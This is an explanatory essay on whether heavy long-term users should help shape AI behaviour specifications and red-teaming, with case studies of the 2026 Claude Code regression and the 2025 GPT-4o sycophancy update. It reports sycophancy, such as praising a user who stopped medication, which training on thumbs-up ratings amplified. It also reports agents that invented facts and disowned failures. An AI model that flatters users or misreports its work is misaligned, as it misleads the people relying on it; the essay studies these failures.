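# Including heavy long-term users in AI behaviour specification and red-teaming

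## What heavy users might know and why their input is disputed

Companies that build AI models write behaviour specifications, which describe how the models should behave, and then look for cases where the models don't follow them. A specification covers what a model should refuse, what it should do without instructions, and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Companies look for failures in several ways, including evaluations and red-teaming. An evaluation is a fixed test that a developer can repeat on every new version of a model. Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses.

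Neither specifying an AI model's behaviour nor red-teaming it formally requires anyone who uses the model a lot. Some people have spent hours a day with the same family of models for months or years. Supporters of involving them believe they notice faults no test covers. Sceptics answer that these users are few and unusual, that nobody chose them, and that a company that gives them influence may end up building for its most devoted customers at the expense of everyone else.

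### Specifications, red teams and heavy users

The two specifications that matter most here are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model, Claude. The Model Spec began as a draft in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). The current version dates from 29 October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how OpenAI regrouped the guidance around five values. *Claude's Constitution* calls the document the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude and explains that Anthropic wrote it with Claude as the main reader, whereas OpenAI wrote the Model Spec chiefly for people.

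OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and a reply that dwells on the need to justify the business ethically counts as a violation. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the spec, partly because training can teach unintended behaviour.

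Publishing a model's specification lets users both report breaches of it and object to what it says. "The model lectured me about tobacco" reports a breach, while "The model should lecture people about tobacco" objects to the specification itself. OpenAI says it publishes partly so that people can tell a bug from a feature, and Anthropic gives much the same reason. OpenAI has also consulted the public on the text. One user can establish that a breach occurred, but an objection to the specification concerns how the model should treat a great many people.

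*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of red-teaming: by experts, who mount sophisticated attacks; by the public, who may find everyday failures and odd uses that experts did not anticipate; and by programs that generate hostile prompts at scale. It separates all three from field testing, in which researchers watch people use a system normally over several sessions. In a user audit, which borrows from both red-teaming and field testing, ordinary users carry out an organised search for harmful or faulty behaviour. Researchers who study such audits claim that users find what experts overlook. Most heavy users are closer to field-test participants, because they want the system to work and come across its failures by accident.

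A heavy long-term user is someone who uses a system far more than most users do and has done so for months or years. This excludes someone who has asked a chatbot one question a week since 2023, and a programmer who took up a coding assistant last month and now runs it ten hours a day. The definition does not require skill, meaning the ability to get good work out of the system and to judge whether the work is good. People who paste the same request every morning and never check the answer do not become experts through repetition. We can therefore learn little about heavy users from evidence about skilled ones unless somebody has measured both use and skill.

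A heavy user may detect a fault, diagnose its cause or prescribe a remedy, and can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Suppose a novelist who has shown drafts to a model for a year notices that it now praises everything. The novelist has detected a common fault called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user against the facts or the user's interest. The novelist then decides that the company has switched to a cheaper model, but this diagnosis depends on facts about training and deployment that the company has and the novelist lacks. Finally, the novelist demands the old version back. That prescription would affect people who never had the problem, and the novelist is in no position to settle what they should get.

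### Older arguments for involving users

In the early 1970s the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with Norway's Iron and Metalworkers Union to give workers more influence over the computer systems entering their workplaces. Kuhn and Winograd (1996), in *Participatory Design*, trace the Scandinavian school of that name to this work. In DEMOS, one of the school's Swedish projects, staff at a locomotive repair shop objected to a new planning system, at first because of how much time it allowed for each task. After studying the system together, union members and researchers concluded that the bigger problem was its assumptions that the work could be deskilled and that only management should do the planning. The workers had noticed a real problem, and the diagnosis changed once they had technical help.

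In UTOPIA, a later project with Nordic graphics workers, interviews produced poor requirements because much of what a skilled worker knows, such as when a page "looks right", never comes out in answers to questions. The researchers got better results by having workers act out their jobs on mock-ups. If heavy AI users have similar tacit knowledge, a feedback form will miss most of it.

The analogy with AI has fairly severe limits. *Scandinavian Design* (Ehn) grounds the tradition in a commitment to industrial democracy. Its participants represented fellow workers, and labour agreements guaranteed them real control over the outcome. Heavy chatbot users represent nobody and have no such agreement. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) seeks to revive the approach for AI, but mostly for systems that people build on top of large general-purpose models, because the cost and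 scale of training those models put them beyond any community process. Behaviour specifications apply to the general-purpose models themselves, which the paper largely leaves out.

In market research, Eric von Hippel of MIT's business school argued in *Lead Users* (von Hippel, 1986) that companies in fast-moving fields should study people whose strong needs today will become general months or years later. His two conditions for lead users, spelled out in *Predicting the Source of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988), are that they face a need before most of the market does and that they stand to gain a lot from a solution. Von Hippel and Urban (1988) cite earlier research in which users had developed 82 percent of the commercialised scientific instruments studied.

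Heavy use alone satisfies neither condition for being a lead user. Someone may use a model all day for a purpose that will never spread. Von Hippel thought that familiarity gets in the way of new ideas. He cites an experiment in which people learned a complicated way to solve water-jar puzzles and then met puzzles with a simple solution. Of those people, 81 percent kept using the complicated method, while nobody in the untrained comparison group used it. Lead users are just as constrained by what they know, but they already know conditions that others will meet later.

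Von Hippel also checked the lead users' ideas against other users' preferences, a step that advocates of heavy users tend to skip. In a study of software for designing circuit boards, his team asked experts from five lead-user firms to specify the best system they could, then sent other users a description of it alongside rival options. Of the 71 who returned usable answers, 78.6 percent ranked the experts' system first. This is good evidence for that product, but von Hippel warned that early adopters usually differ from the people who follow them, so such agreement needs to be tested for each time.

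*A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight kinds of involvement by how much power they give people over decisions. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its Model Cities programme for poor neighbourhoods, did not count the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, as participation. Informing, consultation and placation let people hear, speak and advise, but officials still decide. Only partnership, delegated power and citizen control give people some of the power to decide. Arnstein called consultation alone "window-dressing" because it carries no assurance that anyone will act on what people say. Public feedback on the Model Spec counts as consultation on this scale, since staff inside the company approve the final text.

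Arnstein's own examples make consultation look more useful than her ranking does. In Denver, planners saw that local shopkeepers overcharged poor residents and concluded that the residents needed consumer education. The residents explained that the same shops gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The planners had found the problem, but the residents corrected the diagnosis. Surveys worked less well, because people ask for the options they know about. Mothers kept asking for small playgrounds, and Arnstein suspected that they would have ranked these lower had they known that free health insurance was an option.

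Later critics applied her complaint to AI. In *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) warn of "participation washing", in which an organisation stages involvement for show. They argue that consultation becomes a performance when experts do not take up participants' recommendations. They also point out that users already do unpaid work for these systems by correcting their errors, as heavy users do when they file careful bug reports. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) draws on an analysis of recent projects and interviews with 12 AI researchers and practitioners. It reports that practice varies enormously and that there is a good deal of unspoken disagreement. Elmqvist and colleagues add that most participation in AI comes after developers have made the core design decisions.

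### What volume of use can and cannot buy

OpenAI acknowledges that real usage includes many rare situations that "only show up at scale". Heavy users see more of these situations than anyone else, and how useful that is depends on simple arithmetic.

If a failure has the same, independent chance *p* of occurring in every conversation, the probability that it occurs at least once in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1 in 2,000, that probability is about 2.5 percent for a tester who holds 50 conversations and about 78 percent for a user who has held 3,000, or roughly eight a day for a year.

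Sixty testers with 50 conversations each also hold 3,000 conversations in total, and they reach the same 78 percent. A company that wants more conversations can hire more people or automate the prompts, so volume alone is not a reason to include heavy users.

The sixty may even do better, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. Suppose the failure occurs only in conversations about tax, which make up one conversation in twenty, and affects one in a hundred of those. The overall rate is still one in 2,000. A heavy user who asks only about tax will see it about thirty times in 3,000 conversations and may learn a lot about when it happens, but one who never asks about tax will never see it. Sixty testers with a normal mixture of questions still have a 78 percent chance of seeing it between them.

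Some advantages, such as accumulated history with the system, do not add up across testers in this way. If a fault sets in only after a hundred sessions on the same account, no number of testers who each stop at fifty will find it. Such faults are plausible because many products now store facts about the user and carry them into later conversations. Schwartz and colleagues argue that static tests can miss failures that appear only over longer periods, and they recommend experiments that follow people over days or weeks. Theirs is a position paper and does not estimate how many failures the usual tests miss. A company could pay testers to stay for a year, but they would then be heavy long-term users themselves.

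Another advantage of heavy long-term users is that they remember how the system used to behave. Newcomers can tell that a model gives up quickly on hard problems, but not that it gives up sooner than it did in March. Developers can make that comparison by rerunning old evaluations or by running an A/B test, which gives two versions to two groups of users and compares what they do or prefer. Users' memories are therefore most useful for behaviour that nobody thought to measure. They are also unreliable, because people raise their demands as they get used to a tool, so a model that has not changed can seem to have declined.

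Heavy users may also be better at recognising failures. The formula gives the chance that a failure occurs, but somebody still has to notice it. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice recognises this failure one time in ten and a skilled user one time in two. If sixty novices have 50 conversations each, there is a 14 percent chance that at least one of them catches it, compared with 53 percent for one skilled user with 3,000 conversations. More novices would close the gap, but only if they can recognise the failure at all, and most may be unable to recognise a subtle error in a legal argument. Skill is still the weakest of these arguments for heavy users in particular, because a company can hire skilled testers who have hardly used its product. Heavy users can also miss a fault because they have learned to phrase their requests around it.

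### Whose wishes the feedback carries

One sound report is enough to show that a bug exists, whoever sends it. But to assess a request for a change, the company needs to know how many people want it.

In a hypothetical example, heavy users make up 5 percent of all users and send 60 percent of the feedback. Eighty percent of heavy users and 30 percent of other users want a certain change. Support for the change is then 0.60 × 80 + 0.40 × 30 = 60 percent in the feedback, but only 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 30 = 32.5 percent among all users. A company relying on the feedback would see majority support for a change that about two thirds of its users do not want.

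This input is unrepresentative, meaning that the contributors differ from the affected population in ways that change the answer. If the company knows how much each correspondent uses the product, it can correct this particular distortion by weighting heavy users' messages at 5 percent of the total instead of 60, and everyone else's at 95 percent, which brings the result back to 32.5.

The correction works only if the people who write in are representative of their own group, and there is little reason to expect that, because people who want a change usually have more motive to write than people who are content. Suppose that in both groups those who want the change are three times as likely to send feedback as those who do not, while heavy users still send 60 percent of it. Support in the heavy users' feedback rises from 80 to about 92 percent, and in the other users' feedback from 30 to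 about 56 percent. The raw total now shows 78 percent in favour. Reweighting by usage lowers that to 58 percent, which still shows a majority in favour although the true figure is still 32.5 percent.

Usage logs can't correct this error, because it depends on the opinions of people who stayed silent. The company has to survey a random sample of them and get most of that sample to answer. Even then, the figures will leave out people who are affected by a model but don't use it.

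### Capture from either side

Capture is control of a consultation by one interest, either a faction of users or the company. A faction of users can dominate the process without cheating or even organising, as in the invented example of the 5 percent, but organising helps. If those heavy users doubled their mail and nobody else did, apparent support would rise from 60 to 67.5 percent even though nobody had changed their mind.

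The company can also co-opt the people it consults. Arnstein described city agencies that put a few hand-picked residents on boards where officials could outvote them, and mayors who boasted in private of hiring militant leaders to muzzle them. She also reported a government staff study which found that residents taking part in the Model Cities programme came disproportionately from the upwardly mobile working class, so their consent to a plan was poor evidence of what unemployed or young residents wanted. An AI company has gentler means, such as early access to new models or an invitation to headquarters, and these may be enough to co-opt a heavy user who depends on the product and enjoys the attention.

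The obvious safeguards against these two dangers conflict. A company that picks its own panel can keep an organised faction out, but it can just as easily pick people who will agree with it. If users choose their own delegates, the company loses that power and the most motivated users gain it. Moving up Arnstein's ladder does not resolve the conflict, because she ranked participation by how much power people hold. Giving heavy users a binding vote would not make them more like the other 95 percent, and it would make the difference more harmful.

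## Claude Code users report faults that internal tests missed

In March and April 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. The agent reads and edits a programmer's files, runs commands and can keep going for many steps on its own. In its first public replies, Anthropic mostly defended its settings and told people how to change them. On 23 April it published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes the company had made. Users had noticed real faults before the company's tests detected them, although their explanations were much less reliable.

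### What Anthropic changed

Claude models reason in text before they act. More reasoning usually gives better results, but it takes longer and uses more tokens, the units of text that count against a subscriber's usage limit. An effort setting in Claude Code controls this tradeoff. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default effort to high, and some users complained that the program seemed frozen because the model thought for so long. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium and explained why in a dialog box. It restored the high default on 7 April.

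The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. Anthropic also stores a temporary copy of each recent conversation, which makes the next request cheaper, and discards the copy after the session has been inactive for a while. If the user then sends another message, the model has to process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) gives an extreme example from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, in which one such message in a 900,000-token session could use up a significant part of a user's limit.

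To reduce this cost, on 26 March Anthropic began removing old reasoning from any session that had been idle for over an hour. The program was supposed to do this once, when the user came back, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, keeping only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. As the model lost the record of why it had chosen its approach, it repeated itself and made odd choices. The removals also kept invalidating the stored copy, and Anthropic believes this is why other users reported that their limits were draining too fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

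The third change came on 16 April with a new model, Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy. Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, telling it to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and most final responses to 100 words. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time to measure their effects, and one evaluation showed that this line caused a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

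### Why staff and evaluations missed the faults

Many software companies have their staff use the company's product in their daily work, a practice known as dogfooding. Anthropic does this with Claude Code, so its staff presumably included many heavy users. But too few of them used the exact version that customers had, and many used one meant for testing new features. An experiment that ran only on Anthropic's internal servers made the March bug harder to reproduce. An unrelated change to how the program displays reasoning also hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The bug had already passed human and automated code review and several kinds of software test. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause once they were looking for it.

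Anthropic's own staff did not catch the bug, which complicates the argument for heavy users. Outside users had the public version and used it in all the ordinary ways, including leaving sessions idle over lunch. A company can get some of that benefit by having its staff use the public version, and Anthropic has promised to move more of its staff to it.

InfoQ's conclusion that internal tests caught none of the three problems is a little unfair in the case of the first. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company accepted the loss in quality, much as OpenAI released a 2025 update to GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. Users who objected were disagreeing with Anthropic about how much quality to give up for speed.

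Several weeks of internal testing showed no problem with the length limit because the evaluations were too narrow. An individual user probably could not have done better. If a user's success rate fell from 80 to 77 percent, they would need about 2,900 comparable tasks under each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5 percent significance level, and the limit was in place for four days. Anthropic found this fault with a broader set of evaluations, which it ran because of complaints about the other two faults.

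Automated review may also take over some of the work that users did here. Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the code changes responsible. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the caching bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic has also promised to run broad evaluations on every change to the system prompt and to release risky changes gradually. Still, it says it was ultimately able to identify and fix the problems because people sent feedback from inside the program or posted specific, reproducible examples online. Anthropic had reason to flatter its customers during the backlash, but it was also embarrassing to admit that it had needed their help.

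### One heavy user's logs

On 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a complaint on Claude Code's public GitHub page. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* gives its title as "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates." The complaint drew more than 2,200 reactions within days. Press reports treated the analysis in it as Laurenzo's, but Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data work to Ben Vanik. The logs also seem to be Vanik's, because Vanik (2026) says in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* that Claude produced the text from "my extensive data".

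The analysis covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April. They contain 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls (single actions such as reading a file or running a command). Most of the measures record what the model did, so they do not depend on anyone's memory of how good it used to be.

| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per file edited | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
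| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections ("oh wait") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The model had stopped studying the code before changing it. In the last days of the data, from 24 March, interruptions rose again, to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls, around the time the caching bug appeared.

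The figures are good evidence that something had gone wrong for this user, since they all moved in the same direction, but they are a weaker measure of how much Claude Code had declined. In early March Vanik went from running one to three sessions at a time to running ten or more across ten projects. Requests to the model rose from about 1,500 in February to about 119,000 in March, while the number of prompts Vanik typed hardly changed. Someone supervising that many agents may interrupt more often simply because the job is different. The good period also provides little data. Its 6.2 percent represents 72 edits, which implies a total of under 1,200, compared with roughly 15,000 in the period from 8 March. Nobody complained when the number of files read per edit fell from 21.8 to 6.3 within those good weeks.

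Vanik wrote a script to catch the model stopping early or disowning a failure by looking for phrases such as "should I continue?" It fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. This is one of the most striking figures but probably the least useful, because Vanik added each phrase to the script after seeing the model use it, so a low count for earlier weeks was almost guaranteed.

### What the users got wrong

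Vanik blamed the decline on reduced reasoning and tied it to a feature, introduced in early March, that removed the model's reasoning from the logs. The share of reasoning that was hidden rose from 1.5 percent on 5 March to 100 percent a week later. A separate report of declining quality appeared on 8 March, the day the share passed 50 percent. Cherny replied that the feature only hid the reasoning and did not change how much the model reasoned. He added that Claude, when analysing the logs, might have concluded from the missing text that the model had not reasoned.

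Vanik's numbers support Cherny's point that hiding the reasoning did not shorten it. Each block of reasoning carries a coded signature, and in the 7,146 blocks where the reasoning was still visible, the signature's length correlated very closely with the reasoning's length (0.971). Vanik could therefore use the signatures to estimate the length of the hidden reasoning. The median was about 2,200 characters up to 8 February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 once all the reasoning was hidden.

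But the reasoning had become much shorter before that, so Vanik was partly right. Cherny accepted that two other changes would have affected its length. These were the medium default and adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason and became the default on 9 February, the day after Vanik's baseline ends. A few hours later Cherny looked at five transcripts from another user, whose sessions had all run on high effort. In the turns where the model had invented facts, such as a version number, it had done no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested temporarily switching adaptive thinking off. One person in the discussion said this made a huge difference, but another tried it and kept getting poor results.

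Anthropic's postmortem lists three causes, all of which came after the February fall in Vanik's data, and adaptive thinking is not among them. InfoQ says that the reported symptoms align closely with these causes. The kinds of symptom do match, but the dates match only from March onwards. Either the February figures are noise, which is possible with so little data, or adaptive thinking did some harm that the postmortem leaves out.

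A more popular theory was that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the model. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes users speculating that the company wanted to cut costs or free up computing power for Mythos, a stronger model it was then testing. Anthropic denied this. Vanik tested a related rumour, that quality was worst during American working hours, and found that after 8 March the model reasoned slightly less outside those hours. He still concluded that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to load, because the amount of reasoning varied more from hour to hour than before, though one of the hours he compared had only 13 observations.

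The suspicion about cost is harder to dismiss than the one about hidden reasoning. Two of the three changes were meant to save time or tokens, and the company admitted to Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*. Even with many session logs, users can't see why a company made a decision.

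Anthropic's first diagnosis was incomplete as well. When Cherny answered Laurenzo's complaint, the medium default and the caching bug were both still in effect. His reply dealt with settings and display, and Anthropic then closed the complaint. Users were right that a fault existed, though neither they nor Anthropic could fully explain it yet.

### Who wanted the higher default

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort level from high to medium after some users complained that high effort was slow and expensive. Others then complained that the model felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and made the effort selector more visible, but it reports that "most users retained the medium effort default." It reversed the change anyway after more complaints, and later gave Opus 4.7 a default one step above high.

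A minority appears to have overridden the majority's choice. The people who objected could have changed the setting for themselves with a single command, and it would have carried over to later sessions. The higher default makes everyone else wait longer and reach their usage limits sooner unless they change it. One commenter under Cherny's reply guessed that most people use Claude Code to fix ordinary web pages and would happily trade some intelligence for speed. Laurenzo and Vanik's work involved graphics drivers and dozens of agents, so their experience is a poor guide to what those people need.

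However, keeping a default is weak evidence of wanting it. Another commenter did not know about the change until the quality of the output "nosedived", and lost about a day of work. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that people on the Pro plan could not change the setting in Anthropic's desktop app or in Cowork, its agent for office work.

The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. Users notice a slow answer and can turn the effort down, but a subtle error in code may go unnoticed for months, especially by a beginner. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, warned that novice developers would not catch the flaws and would put serious defects into working software. On this view, heavy users were useful to the majority who did not complain, because they could spot damage that those users had not noticed.

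I find the second argument stronger, but it justifies the reversal as a way to protect people from errors, not as something most of them had asked for. The complaints also overlapped with the caching bug, which began on 26 March. Anthropic restored the earlier default on 7 April, three days before fixing the bug. Some people who said in that period that Claude Code had become stupid were presumably describing the bug, but their complaints counted against the newer default.

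Anthropic could have separated the two with an A/B test that assigned effort levels at random and compared how often users had to undo the model's work. Cherny had also proposed a compromise of making high effort the default for business customers only. That would have given many heavy professional users the default they wanted without imposing it on everyone, but it would not have helped beginners working alone.

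### The bugs of August 2025

Anthropic had a similar problem the previous summer. Its *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributed weeks of complaints to three faults in the systems that run its models. The first, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests until a routine change on 29 August made it more common, and it peaked at 16 percent on 31 August. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in the software that prepares models for Google's chips, could make the system discard the most probable next word.

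About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. The misrouting was "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, the next ones probably would too. One person could therefore have problems all afternoon while a colleague doing the same work had none, and both would report their experience accurately. Independent failures, as in the simple formula for *n* conversations, would have been spread more evenly among users. The other two faults produced different symptoms on different systems, which made the reports look even more contradictory.

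The evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not simply look up the bad answers and find what they had in common. These rules protect all users, and I doubt many would want them relaxed, but they make volunteered transcripts more valuable. In April 2026, Cherny could find the turns that lacked reasoning because a user had supplied the identifiers of five conversations.

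After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its live systems. Seven months later its evaluations again proved too narrow. The new faults were in Claude Code and related products. They did not affect the API, which other companies' software uses to connect directly to the models, so checks on the model alone could have found nothing wrong the whole time.

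### How often such complaints are false

Anthropic says that in early March it could not at first distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback. People complain about every model, and Axios mentions rising expectations as an alternative explanation for the decline users perceived that spring.

At least one well-documented false alarm occurred during the same dispute. In April 2026 the makers of the benchmark BridgeBench announced that Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", because its accuracy had fallen from 83.3 to 68.3 percent. According to the news site BeInCrypto, the computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from thirty. On the six tasks common to both runs, Calcraft put the scores at 87.6 and 85.4 percent. (His first figure does not match BridgeBench's, so he may have scored the tasks differently, but the fall is small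 either way.) Claude Code had deteriorated that spring, but the BridgeBench comparison was poor evidence of it.

Other cases are less clear. In August 2024 users said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become less helpful. Anthropic said that an initial investigation had found no widespread issues and that the model had not changed, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. The complaints were probably a false alarm, though Anthropic can overlook a fault for weeks, as it did the following summer. In October 2025 OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reports several small problems and some shifts in behaviour, but no single large problem. When users complained about GPT-5.5 in Codex in May 2026, OpenAI found and fixed two issues that could explain the decline, according to AIScroll's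 *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*.

These cases do not show how often a surge of complaints reflects a real fault, because companies investigate and write about the waves too large to ignore, and nobody counts the small ones that fade away. How a company should interpret a surge depends heavily on that rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a real fault is present in 5 percent of weeks, and that complaints surge in 80 percent of the weeks with a fault and 15 percent of those without. A surge then means a real fault only about 22 percent of the time. Now suppose that somebody posts a reproducible example in half of the weeks with a fault and in 1 percent of the others. When such an example appears, the probability of a real fault is about 72 percent.

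A company therefore has good reason to give more attention to a few careful reports than to a large number of angry ones. Vanik also suggested counting how often all users type things like "no, keep going" and treating a sudden rise as an early warning. The count would include people who never file a report. A beginner whose code has quietly become worse is unlikely to file one, because producing a reproducible example takes skill and time.

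## The GPT-4o update that users liked and testers doubted

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that it flattered them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) describes a Reddit user who told ChatGPT that he was going to stop taking his medication and got a reply that began "I am so proud of you". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

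In the Claude Code case, outside users noticed faults that Anthropic's staff had missed. At OpenAI, some staff sensed the fault before release, but the company overruled them because users in its tests liked the model.

### The checks before release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed updates like this one. Offline evaluations used fixed sets of prompts to measure maths, coding, chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but no evaluation in the release process tracked it.

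Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide, so they were unlikely to catch excessive praise for a bad business plan. OpenAI reserved red-teaming for frontier models and risky new products.

Staff also spent a lot of time talking to each new model in what they called "vibe checks". These testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well and relied partly on taste. Their job was to catch what the automated tests missed.

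Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users. The company looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their usage patterns.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that engineers made many candidate versions of the update and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off.

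It is unclear how specific this warning was. OpenAI says that some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and some testers worried more about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite three employees who said that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the testers had identified the problem and were overruled, rather than only sensing that something was wrong. Each side has a motive to remember the warning as it does.

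OpenAI released HH because of the positive signals from test users, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was trusting evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks, though that is easier to see in hindsight. How much weight the testers deserved depends partly on how often they object to updates that turn out fine, which OpenAI's postmortem doesn't report.

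### Thumbs as a training signal

In the last stage of training, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

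OpenAI says that each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own. A hypothetical example shows how such changes could still do harm when combined. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.8. If thumbs carry 25 percent of the weight, the frank answer wins by about 0.73 to 0.65. At 50 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65, and training then favours flattery in every similar conversation. Two adjustments that each moved 25 percent of the weight to thumbs would therefore cause harm only in combination.

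In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) report an experiment of this kind. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on an answer, which happens to about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, giving hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and keeping the weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) the same. In a live A/B test, hearts rose by 9.7 percent at a weight of 0.1 and by 28 percent at 0.3. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the tone became more "positive and bubbly". Training too hard for hearts also produced a model that kept signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!"

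An A/B test that counted only hearts would have picked the version with the largest weight. OpenAI had a similar problem because it used user approval both to train the update and to choose among the candidates. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up will tend to earn more of them in a test, so the test was a poor check on the training's effects.

Users' taste for flattery is only part of the explanation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models. Before any training on people's preferences, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models were small and none was trained on ChatGPT's thumbs data, so the study does not refute OpenAI's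 explanation of a sudden jump. But it suggests that a lot of flattery would remain without the thumbs signal.

The version OpenAI restored had a milder form of the same problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, from late March, and report that it was among the updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

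### Who noticed after release

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in the company podcast episode *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025) that the fault "was flagged just by a small fraction of our power users" and that most general users had not noticed it. This is the most direct support the case offers for listening to heavy users, but Chen made the remark in passing, without figures, while defending the company's response. The Times reporters write only that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated HH, and vocal users may not be heavy users.

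If Chen is right, OpenAI reversed the update because a minority objected, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's effort setting. But OpenAI had a simpler justification that did not depend on how many people objected, because the flattery breached its published specification.

The complaints were also better at revealing a sudden change than a gradual one. A month earlier, no similar complaints had forced OpenAI to withdraw the March update, GG. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for GG cite early testers who felt the model better understood what people meant, so pre-release testers can like a model that the company later regrets.

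Few users could explain what had gone wrong. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of how ChatGPT users discuss sycophancy, found that about 0.05 percent of the discussion blamed training on human feedback. Many users thought OpenAI had made the model sycophantic on purpose to keep people engaged. There is no evidence that OpenAI wanted a sycophantic model, but it did choose the candidate that brought people back more often. OpenAI's staff also gave different explanations. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the model designer Aidan McLaughlin pointed to a system message with unintended effects, while Joanne Jang, head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback.

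### Approval in the moment and judgement over time

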